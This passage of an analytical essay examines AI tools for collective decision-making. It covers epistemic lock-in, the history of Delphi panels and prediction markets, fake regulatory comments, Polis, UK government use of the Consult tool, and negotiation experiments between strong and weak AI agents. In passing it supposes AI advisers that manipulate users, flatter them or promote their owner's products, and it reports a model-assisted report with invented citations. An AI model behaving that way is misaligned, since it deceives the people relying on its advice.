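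The evidence that AI makes people think alike is weaker. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's combined analysis of 19 studies, which found that using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants standardise the style of code but leave programmers' broader approaches to problems diverse. It adds that approaches are more likely to converge when people care only about the result and leave the method to the AI. Ministers who need a quick answer may use an AI adviser this way.

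AI systems may also lose independent evidence to check themselves against. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI could report news that other AI systems then absorb and repeat. A claim with one source might then appear to have a hundred.

Trust lock-in could make all these problems harder to correct. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that are widely used, so an early tool could keep its position after better ones appear. Forethought describes two ways this might happen. Someone with an agenda could build a supposedly neutral adviser that manipulates its users. More probably, a mediocre tool could win early users, then praise itself and disparage its rivals because its owner profits. Even if researchers solved alignment a few years later, people might still be taking advice from the older system.

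Forethought is most concerned about tools that judge which public claims are true. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have. As AI takes over that work, irresponsible organisations could build one too, so trustworthy builders have a reason to start early.

Lock-in could happen even without a single dominant adviser. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a scenario in which groups each defer more and more to their own AI, until the AIs manage the groups' resources and trade with one another. Each group would trust its adviser completely and have no reason to reconsider. This is close to the opposite of what Goldhaber hopes for, and it could happen even if every adviser did exactly what its own group wanted.

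## How earlier technologies for collective judgement fared

People built tools to improve collective judgement long before language models. Several worked well in tests, and most of the problems came later, when officials had no reason to use the results, outsiders stood to gain by distorting them, or the owners found a more profitable use for the tool.

### Expert panels and meeting software

In the late 1940s researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the Delphi technique to collect experts' judgements without a meeting, where loud or senior people tend to dominate. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and after a few rounds the median becomes the group's answer. For example, five engineers might estimate that a technology will take 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 years, which gives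 a median of 10. If the one who said 40 explains that regulators have never approved anything like it, and this persuades the people who said 10 and 12 to move to 20 and 25, the median rises to 20.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of experiments, found that Delphi groups did better than simple combinations of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured ways of running a group. Rowe (2001) adds that laboratory studies used simplified versions of Delphi with different kinds of panellists and feedback, so one study's result may not apply elsewhere.

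Delphi spread anyway, from forecasts about weapons and automation to business, health care and education. McKiernan (2007) repeats an early claim that it predicted a new product's sales to within 4–5%, compared with errors of about 20% for unstructured forecasts. Evidence from a single product can't explain the technique's popularity. Delphi was also cheap, and the organisation that commissioned a panel chose the experts and the questions and could ignore the answer.

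Group decision support systems were designed to improve meetings. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Arizona and elsewhere put groups in rooms of networked computers, where everyone could type ideas at once, often anonymously, and then sort and vote on them. Companies such as IBM reported saving a lot of time. Big groups usually produced more ideas this way than by talking, because nobody had to wait for a turn, but the evidence that they made better decisions was mixed. The rooms also needed a trained facilitator, and companies often stopped using them when that person changed jobs. An AI facilitator would remove this dependence on a trained person.

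### Forecasts that intelligence agencies didn't use

From 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supported two ways of collecting forecasts from many people. The first was a prediction market on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, so a price of $0.60 implies a chance of about 60%. The classified market used points instead of money, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it.

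The second was a tournament between research teams, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, in which members of the public stated probabilities directly. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It trained people to use base rates and avoid common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to the best forecasters, the original superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second.

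*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the classified market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, and that the Good Judgment Project's methods were more accurate still. Yet one official estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its lifetime. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the public's forecasts in a finished report. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought that running a permanent service was not a research agency's job. The market's funding ended in 2020.

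Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could last beyond the research stage, and grouped their answers by obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the tools' accuracy | 48% |
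| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that users couldn't follow | 8% |

These explanations are perceptions, and the researchers found most of the interviewees through their own contacts. One interviewee thought managers feared having a record of their mistakes. Another noted that the market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. An analyst who never used the market said he had assumed its users were bored people without real jobs.

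Another interviewee argued that most major foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That objection is weaker when a decision has a clear threshold, as in the earlier example of two AI companies, where the case for pausing depended on whether the risk was above 20%. But few real decisions have a threshold that everyone has agreed on.

Most of those who complained of low interest thought one powerful supporter could fix it, for instance by putting the forecasts in the president's daily briefing. Of those asked, 60% said analysts should have to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared a requirement would make citing the forecasts a formality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later proposed again that the office overseeing the intelligence agencies adopt crowd forecasting.

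### Prediction markets

An earlier American project ended before anyone had the chance to use or ignore it. In 2001 DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, began to fund prediction markets on questions it cared about. The best known, the Policy Analysis Market, would have covered military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* gives an account from inside the team.

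The designers wanted traders to price combinations of events, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and the price of oil. These are conditional forecasts, which AI systems have so far made badly. They are difficult for markets because there are so many combinations. Eight yes-or-no events can combine in 256 ways, which requires 255 independent prices, and few people will want to trade on any one combination. In the team's first trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. The team then developed an automated market maker, software that is always ready to trade on any combination. It was the most accurate design tested in laboratory experiments where six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices.

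On 28 July 2003 two senators accused the project of planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The defence secretary cancelled it the next morning, before public trading had begun. Hanson says the accusation was false and that nobody in Congress had checked it. Science News reported that the developers had made a publicity mistake by speculating on their website that users might suggest markets on terrorist attacks and assassinations. The Senate had already voted to end the office's funding because of privacy fears about a different project. So the cancellation is not evidence of how accurate the market would have been.

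Commercial prediction markets have since grown very large. The table shows figures for the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, from Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

| Month | Total trading | Share on politics | Share on sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8 billion | 91% | 2% |
| October 2024 | $4.5 billion | 71% | 24% |
| July 2025 | $2.0 billion | 13% | 43% |
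| July 2026 | $53.0 billion | 2% | 79% |

Political trading was about $735 million in July 2024, during a presidential campaign, and $896 million in July 2026. But companies that earn money from trading have little reason to offer questions that matter to ministries but interest few gamblers. Financial and economic contracts made up less than 1% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*.

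Popular prediction markets can be accurate. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied the 2024 US election with data that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, the markets without low betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), against 0.241 to 0.252 for poll-based forecasts. Critics had called the traders too unrepresentative to trust, and Kalshi's were 86% men, with half under 30. Crane and Strumpf credit the accuracy to heavy traders, who seek profit and whose bets didn't follow the politics of where they lived.

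One election is weak evidence for such a large difference. A forecast that gave Donald Trump a 58% chance scored 0.176 because he won, but it would have scored 0.336 if he had lost, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model on 24 House races, whose markets had attracted less than $250,000 in total. A market on whether two AI laboratories will keep a promise to pause might attract even less unless somebody paid people to trade.

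Some participants could also decide the result themselves. Dan Berkovitz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, gave the example of bets on whether a person will say a particular word, according to The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026). An AI executive could likewise bet on whether their company will pause, then decide whether it does.

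Sports betting has also put the markets' legal position in doubt. Forty states and the District of Columbia told the CFTC that sports contracts are "indistinguishable from traditional sports betting", and appeals courts have disagreed about whether state gambling laws apply (Proskauer's *CFTC Moves To Reinforce Federal Authority Over Event Contracts* (2026)). In December the CFTC proposed to ban marketing that makes trading look like casino gambling or hides payments to influencers (The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026)). If sports betting turns courts or voters against the exchanges, the exchanges could lose their political and economic markets too.

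### Public comments by the million

US regulators have to consider public comments when they write rules, whereas intelligence agencies don't have to consider their forecasts. Online comment systems were expected to give ordinary people a voice in a process that lobbyists had dominated.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal, and a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million opposing it (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

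According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the companies had paid marketing firms more than $4 million to collect support, or roughly 50 cents for each fake comment. Investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the alarm over fake comments is overwrought and misunderstands the process. An agency isn't holding a referendum, so one comment that points out a serious flaw in a rule should count for more than a million copies of a slogan. This is a good reply to the fear that fake comments outvoted the public, but it is less convincing now that AI can write a million different comments, each with an argument that somebody has to read. Farrell and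 Schneier note in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught the 2017 fakes because they were relatively crude.

The duty to consider comments also made them worth faking. Nobody had much reason to manipulate the intelligence agencies' market, because almost nobody acted on its forecasts.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, an open-source program for collecting opinions, makes this kind of flooding less useful by identifying agreement across groups instead of counting supporters. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to one another, which removes the usual way quarrels start.

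Polis records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which people's votes differ most, and places everyone on a map with those directions as its axes. A clustering program uses the map to group people who vote alike. To find common ground, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) within that group, and multiplies the estimates together.

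Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. A statement supported by 78 of the first group and 3 of the second has 81% support overall, but scores only 0.96 × 0.18 = 0.18. A statement supported by 60 and 15 of them has 75% support overall and scores 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.54, so Polis ranks it higher. Polis has the same aim as Community Notes, but it shows each group's support directly. Fake accounts that all vote the same way would mostly form their own group, though an organiser who spread them across the map could still do damage.

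Volunteers in Taiwan used Polis in vTaiwan, a consultation process that began in 2014 after students occupied the parliament. Its best-known case was Uber in 2015. Supporters of Uber and of ordinary taxis disagreed strongly at first, but both sides supported statements about insurance, safety and fair treatment, and the government drew on these in new rules. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

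By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, about 80% of which are usually said to have led to government action. That is far better than the intelligence agencies' record with forecasts, but the cases weren't a random sample of policy, since most concerned digital business and an agency normally had to agree to take part before a case went ahead. The government had no duty to follow the results, which critics in Taiwan saw as the main weakness. Activity faded after 2018.

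### Why Wikipedia lasted

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles had to pass a long review by experts. Nupedia finished only about two dozen articles before it closed, while Wikipedia, which let anyone edit, has grown to millions. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica articles on 42 science topics. They found, on average, about four mistakes in each Wikipedia article and three in each Britannica article, though Britannica disputed the method.

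Wikipedia threatened encyclopedia publishers as much as the prediction market threatened senior analysts, but publishers couldn't stop their customers from reading it. Vandalism was easy to undo because every page keeps its old versions and an editor can restore one in seconds. Editors had to cite published sources, so people who disagreed could check them. Wikipedia belongs to a non-profit funded by donations, which gains nothing by making readers angry or keeping them on the site longer.

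Wikipedia's task was also easier. Its editors summarise what others have already published, so readers can't use it to find out whether a rival company will keep its word. Tools that trace claims to their sources are similar enough for the same approach to work, but verification tools are not, because they need the consent of the party being inspected.

### Whether AI tools will repeat the internet's record

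The internet was supposed to improve public debate by letting anyone publish and check claims. A reader of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* who went online in the early 1990s remembers that it partly worked. People cared about their reputations and manners, and systems worked without anyone in charge. The reader places the turning point some time after Facebook's launch, when the company began to measure how much people used the site and learned that anger kept them there. This is one person's memory, but prediction markets similarly moved from elections to football to increase use.

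On this view, AI is at the stage the internet had reached before that change. Models already flatter their users, and the pressure on them will grow as companies and governments demand systems that pursue their goals more effectively. *Building Political Superintelligence* adds that AI is far more centralised than the printing press, because a company can alter its model remotely at any time, which nobody could do to a printed book.

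Supporters can reply that AI tools can do some of the thinking, whereas the internet only moved information. The tools could group 22 million comments by argument, run a Delphi panel in an afternoon, or forecast questions nobody wants to bet on. The reader who first compared AI with the internet on Douglas's post was more hopeful about systems that outdo the best human negotiators, but thought it might be hard to build one that people could tell wasn't secretly favouring its developer.

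The reply is right about some of the earlier failures and has little bearing on others.

| Earlier obstacle | Where it appeared | What AI that does the thinking would change |
|---|---|---|
| Too little skilled labour | Meeting software, thin markets | Removes most of it |
| Forecasts without reasons | Classified prediction market | Supplies reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| Accuracy that threatened insiders | Classified prediction market | Little, and a better forecaster may be a bigger threat |
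| No duty to act on results | Classified prediction market, vTaiwan | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Net neutrality comments | Makes both faking and detection cheaper |
| Commercial pressure | Prediction markets, social networks | Nothing, unless the tool has another source of money |

Social networks also show that a tool can do cognitive work for the wrong purpose. Their ranking software selects what billions of people read, a job that editors used to do, and is designed to hold their attention.

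Douglas hopes that trying weaker AI tools early will better prepare institutions for stronger ones, but American officials had ten years to get used to the classified prediction market and still didn't adopt it.

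## How governments have used language models so far

Governments have taken up language models much faster than American intelligence agencies took up crowd forecasts, and they use them mostly to read and sort text. The best-measured use is in public consultations, where a government asks people about a proposal before deciding on it. There is far less evidence that a model's output has changed a decision.

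### How a model sorts a consultation

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample, list the common themes, then go through every response and mark which themes it contains. This takes months and costs up to £100,000 per consultation, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator is a government team whose tool, Consult, does most of the work of sorting responses by theme. Consult is part of Humphrey, a suite of AI tools for civil servants.

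The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an official record of Consult in May 2025. With the staff checks that the Incubator describes, the process works roughly like this:

1. A language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It reads the responses in batches and proposes themes. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, these might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
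3. It merges the themes from all the batches into a shorter list and rewrites them in neutral words.
4. Officials edit and approve the list.
5. The model assigns each response to one or more themes.
6. Officials check some or all of these assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

Meaning can be lost at each stage. Suppose a salon owner writes that she would support a licence for lip fillers if small businesses got help with the fee, because the last set of rules closed her sister's salon. The software might record only that she agrees and mentions "cost to business", omitting her condition and her evidence about the earlier rules. An official could find both in the original response, but would need a reason to open it.

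Merging themes can also remove an unusual point altogether, such as a conflict with an existing law that might be mentioned in only one response. The model then can't assign any response to that theme. Checking a sample protects common themes much better than rare ones. An official who reads 59 random responses has a 95% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 5% of all responses. For a theme that appears in one response in a thousand, she would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance.

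### What the evaluations measured

Evaluators compare the model's themes with a person's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model adds wrong themes or misses correct ones. If a reviewer gives a response themes A, B and C, and Consult gives it only A and B, the F1 score is 0.8, because both of Consult's themes are right but it missed one of the three.

The table gives average scores from three evaluations. The first two, both titled *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025; Incubator for AI, 2025), cover Consult. The third, *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025), covers a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

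| Test | AI against a person | One person against another | Had people seen the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (in an earlier test) | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, first check | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, second check | 0.86 | – | Yes |
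| Transport tool, blind test | 0.75 | – | No |
| Transport tool, live consultations | 0.93 | – | Yes |

Consult's first live use was the Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew about 2,000 responses, and six officials checked the themes. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the answers and took a median of 23 seconds over each answer.

On one question, the corrections reversed the order of the two most common themes. Consult had counted 318 responses for the first and 277 for the second, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. Makinson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they call the key driver of policy recommendations. The evaluation describes the top three themes as unchanged because the same three stayed on top, although their order changed. If nobody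 had checked, ministers would have been given the wrong main reason for people's views on that question.

Consult also often missed responses that didn't fit its list of themes. The officials marked a response as "Other", meaning that no listed theme fitted, 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. The officials later thought that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's list before it was shortened. In about a third of the cases where they added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason.

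The consultation on disability benefits was a much larger test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers across 17 questions. Consult scored the same for people with and without a disability. In the main phase, reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, whereas two reviewers gave identical answers only 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

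The test's design weakens that conclusion. Every reviewer edited Consult's answers, so each reviewer's version differed from Consult's by one set of edits, while two reviewers' versions differed from each other by two. If each reviewer independently changed 27% of the answers, both would leave only 53% unchanged, and they would agree on the rest only when they happened to make the same change. Consult's answers could therefore match each reviewer's more often than the reviewers' answers matched each other, even if Consult's were no better.

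The transport department's blind test avoids this problem, because the people who sorted the responses never saw the AI's work. The score was 0.75, compared with 0.93 on live consultations, where staff corrected the AI's answers. Some of the gap may come from differences in the questions, but some probably comes from staff accepting plausible answers they wouldn't have written themselves.

In the blind test the tool also found about 75% of the themes people had found, compared with 90% on live consultations. Google, whose Gemini models the tool runs on, advertises "up to 90% accuracy".

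The blind score of 0.75 is only for sorting responses into themes that people had written. When a model also has to write the themes, its mistakes add up. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which the best model doing both tasks scored only 0.45 against human work.

An earlier test of Consult used a different standard, the judgement of a senior policy adviser. According to DSIT, Consult agreed with the senior adviser on themes 62% of the time, while two junior advisers agreed 70–73% of the time. The advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, and Consult made none.

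In their evaluations, the two departments disagree about what the theme counts are for. The Consult team cares most about whether the ranking of themes is right. The transport department points out that people choose whether to respond, so the most common theme isn't necessarily the public's main view or the one that should influence policy most. It therefore tells staff to focus on checking the list of themes and reading responses for the final report, and makes checking individual theme assignments optional. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it would leave errors like the reversed ranking in Scotland for the final readers to catch.

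### The water review and the savings

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the UK government had set up to review the water industry, used the AI tool Consult on its call for evidence. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts checked the results in 22 hours.

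According to the Independent Water Commission (2025), 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns, so the task was less varied than it sounds. About 4,100 of the campaign responses didn't fit the questionnaire, and the Commission handled them separately. Policy experts also read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups individually. The AI therefore mainly sorted short answers to set questions, where mistakes matter least.

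The government also said that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison isn't fair, because it is easier to match either of two groups than a specific one. A tool with an independent 55% chance of matching each group would match at least one of them about 80% of the time. The F1 scores are a better comparison, and they also favour Consult, though by less. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

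These tools probably do save time and money. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50–70%, and would save £1.5–4 million a year if the department used it for all its consultations. The tool had analysed 200,000 responses by the end of 2025. The claim that Consult is 400 times cheaper than people covers only sorting the responses, not agreeing and checking the themes or writing the report.

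Consult has spread slowly. In September 2026 the Incubator was testing it on a small number of live consultations, was not accepting new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027.

### Drafting rules and writing reports

Governments have also begun to use models to write the text they publish. In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Officials wanted to cut the time from idea to complete draft to about a month, and the department's top lawyer told staff that a rule didn't have to be perfect. Staff would still review each draft, and the public could still comment on most proposed rules.

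A first draft can shape a rule even if people edit it later. If a model omits an exemption for small airlines, a reviewer checking the wording may not notice, just as officials may accept a plausible list of themes. A count of drafts can't show whether faster drafting led to more errors, court defeats or later corrections, so the department would need to check that too.

Redbox, the British government's own tool for general policy work, summarised long documents and drafted briefing notes. At its peak 5,330 officials used it, but the government stopped developing it after companies built similar features into software that departments already had. The government cites a trial in which one of these products, Microsoft Copilot, saved officials about two weeks a year. Time saved is a poor measure of policy analysis, though, because a briefing written quickly can still leave out the main risk.

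The best-known failure came from a contractor, the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte. In 2025 it reviewed a system that penalises jobseekers, under a contract with Australia's employment department worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing its use of a GPT-4o model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations still stood.

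An updated Australian policy on government use of AI, in effect since December 2025, requires agencies to name someone accountable for each use and to assess its risks. The policy covers agencies' own systems, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped a contractor's invented references. Contracts that require suppliers to disclose and check their use of AI would address that problem more directly.

Rudge could catch these mistakes because a reader can look up a reference. If a summary of 50,000 consultation responses leaves out a theme, only someone who has read the responses could notice. The evaluations of Consult are therefore more useful than a general rule that a person must approve the output.

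### Asking the public

Governments have also used AI in exercises that invite people to suggest and rate ideas. In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky used Polis, the software behind vTaiwan, to ask residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding area what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used its models to group the ideas and summarise where people agreed. More than half of the ideas had the support of over 80% of voters.

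The exercise shows that AI can help a small local government sort through more opinions than its staff could have by hand. It is weaker evidence of agreement on policy, because people could support better health care and more parks without deciding which to pay for first. A 25-year plan also leaves most of the difficult choices for later. The exercise identified popular ideas, but that doesn't show that it changed what the county did.

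California launched Engaged California in February 2025, drawing on Taiwan's experience. The state first used it to ask people affected by that winter's Los Angeles fires about recovery, and later to ask state employees how to make government more efficient. It was meant to be more deliberative than a survey, since participants could respond to each other's views. But the state was free to decide what to do with the results, as Taiwan's government had been.

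### Whether a model has changed a decision

Public statements often blur the difference between processing text and changing a decision. After the water review, the government said that Consult had "helped to speed up" its decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. *AI tool was used in decision to abolish Ofwat* (2025), an article on the technology news site UKTN, then described the tool as having informed and supported the decision.

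The documents support only the claim about speed. The call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and the Commission published its summary on 21 July. Sorting the answers by hand might well have delayed the summary, but nothing published suggests that ministers would have kept Ofwat if people had sorted them. According to DSIT's record, Consult makes no policy decisions.

Consult's possible influence in Scotland was also limited because ministers announced a bill on cosmetic procedures on 6 May 2025, before they published their response to the consultation. The analysis could still have affected what the bill contained, such as which treatments it covered. Showing that it did would require a record of what officials intended before they saw the themes, and governments rarely publish one.

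In 2025 an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to label contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of labelled contracts. The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled.

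The department said that staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so some might have been cancelled without the program, and a list of cancelled contracts can't show which. But the model still affected which contracts staff looked at and what they were told about them. The clearest evidence that AI has influenced a government decision therefore comes from a hurried, inaccurate tool rather than one of the carefully tested systems.

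A ministry could test for the effect directly by giving one group of officials a summary written by people and another group a summary written by AI, asking each to recommend a policy, and comparing the results. It could also have officials write down their preferred option before they see any summary. The published evaluations of Consult and the transport tool measure whether the AI sorts text as people do, which is a necessary first step, but they don't test whether it improves anyone's decisions.

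### Champions, track records and resistance

Forethought argues that a tool must serve the interests of a particular person or group inside an organisation, not only the organisation as a whole, because somebody has to risk their reputation and spend resources to get it adopted. Trust in the tool should then rest on its track record, so builders need to publish where it does badly as well as where it does well.

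Consult fits this description fairly well. Its builders work inside the government, offer it to departments for free, and have published its code and several evaluations. It also takes over work that departments often paid contractors to do, so few officials lose status when they use it. The classified prediction market, by contrast, competed with analysts whose careers depended on their judgement.

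Builders can get a track record for Consult by running it on old consultations that people have already analysed. This is much harder for a tool that mediates between governments, since few past negotiations have complete records and there is no way to know what the parties would have accepted. Forethought suggests building the components and gathering evidence before a tool is good enough to attract strong demand. But a mediator's good record on rent disputes would be little evidence that it could handle negotiations over a pause in AI development.

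Critics can object that neither a champion nor a good record will be enough, because democratic and diplomatic procedures exist partly to stop anyone from quickly changing how a country makes decisions. Legislatures debate bills in several stages, and courts restrict what counts as evidence. Treaties need each government's consent, and in the United States they usually also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Such rules affect even tools that only sort text. DSIT lists unresolved legal concerns about how officials can use AI and still properly read and consider every response.

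This resistance has benefits, since a procedure that keeps out a good mediator for years may also keep out a biased one. Supporters of the tools should therefore be careful about asking governments to weaken their procedures. But officials do much of their work outside the formal procedure, when they draft, summarise and prepare advice, and they already use AI there. A delegation, for example, can use a forecast to plan its position without asking anyone's permission.

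That reply works best for tools that each side uses alone. A shared mediator or inspector needs the consent of all the parties and often a change in the rules, and these shared tools address the coordination failures that private advice leaves in place. The resistance also varies. The program that labelled veterans' contracts needed no vote or public comment and was in use within weeks.

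## Who gains most from the tools

Tools that people can adopt without anyone else's consent can spread quickly, and the powerful may get them first. If more computing power leads to better forecasts and deals, the people who own the most of it will gain first and can use their gains to buy more. Some of the tools could also help small groups conspire against everyone else.

### How an advantage could grow

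*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to AI agents can differ: whether they can use one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number matters because agents do work that people would otherwise do. A company negotiating with a supplier could have some of its thousand agents study the supplier's old contracts and others rehearse the negotiation, while the supplier might have only one agent.

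Extra agents may not add much. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which larger groups of agents did better on complex tasks, but also others in which agents that were too alike repeated each other's work. The gain from adding agents affects whether a gap in resources grows. In an invented example, a large company starts with 100 units of computing power and a small one with 10, and both reinvest everything they gain in a year.

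| How the gain arises | Large company after a year | Small company after a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit earns 20% | 120 | 12 | 10 |
| Each tenfold increase above one unit earns 20 | 140 | 30 | 4.7 |
| The large company takes 2 from the small one by bargaining better | 102 | 8 | 12.8 |

If returns diminish, the ratio of the large company to the small one shrinks, although the gap between them still widens from 90 to 110. The ratio grows only when the large company gains at the small one's expense. Unequal bargaining tools are therefore more worrying than unequal forecasting tools, unless the owner of the better forecast uses it to bargain or trade against others.

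Spending more seems to have added little accuracy in short-range forecasting so far, since the AI that won the Metaculus Cup was far cheaper than its start-up rivals. But a hedge fund with a better system would have little reason to enter a public contest.

Some tools give rich and poor users the same quality. Everyone who reads a post, for example, sees the same Community Note. But an AI delegate that negotiates for its owner works separately for each one, so richer owners can buy better delegates. Forecasts can be shared or kept private. A ministry can publish its forecast, while a trader will keep hers secret because it loses most of its value once other traders have it. Builders who care about equality therefore have a reason to favour tools whose results anyone can read.

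### Strong models against weak ones

Anthropic secretly compared two models in Project Deal, the office market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. It ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly 12–13% of the price. One buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

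The losing side didn't notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a small trial among colleagues, and Anthropic charges more for the stronger model. But if people can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to switch, and competition between providers may not close the gap.

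*The Automated but Risky Game* simulated consumer markets using older AI models. Compared with negotiations between two strong agents, weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid 1–2% more. The weakest buyer agent exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, versus less than 3% for the strongest models. Overspending was more common when the budget was low, so it would do the most harm to people with little money.

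Liang and Xu found that the stronger model got the larger share of the profit when both models came from the same company, but not always when they came from different ones. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%. How patient the owner told the agent to be affected the split most, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment produced.

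Telling an agent to be patient is free, which seems encouraging for weaker parties. But each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be. In real life, a large company can often afford to wait while a small supplier needs the money soon. If the company knows this, it may not believe a supplier's agent that acts as if there were no hurry.

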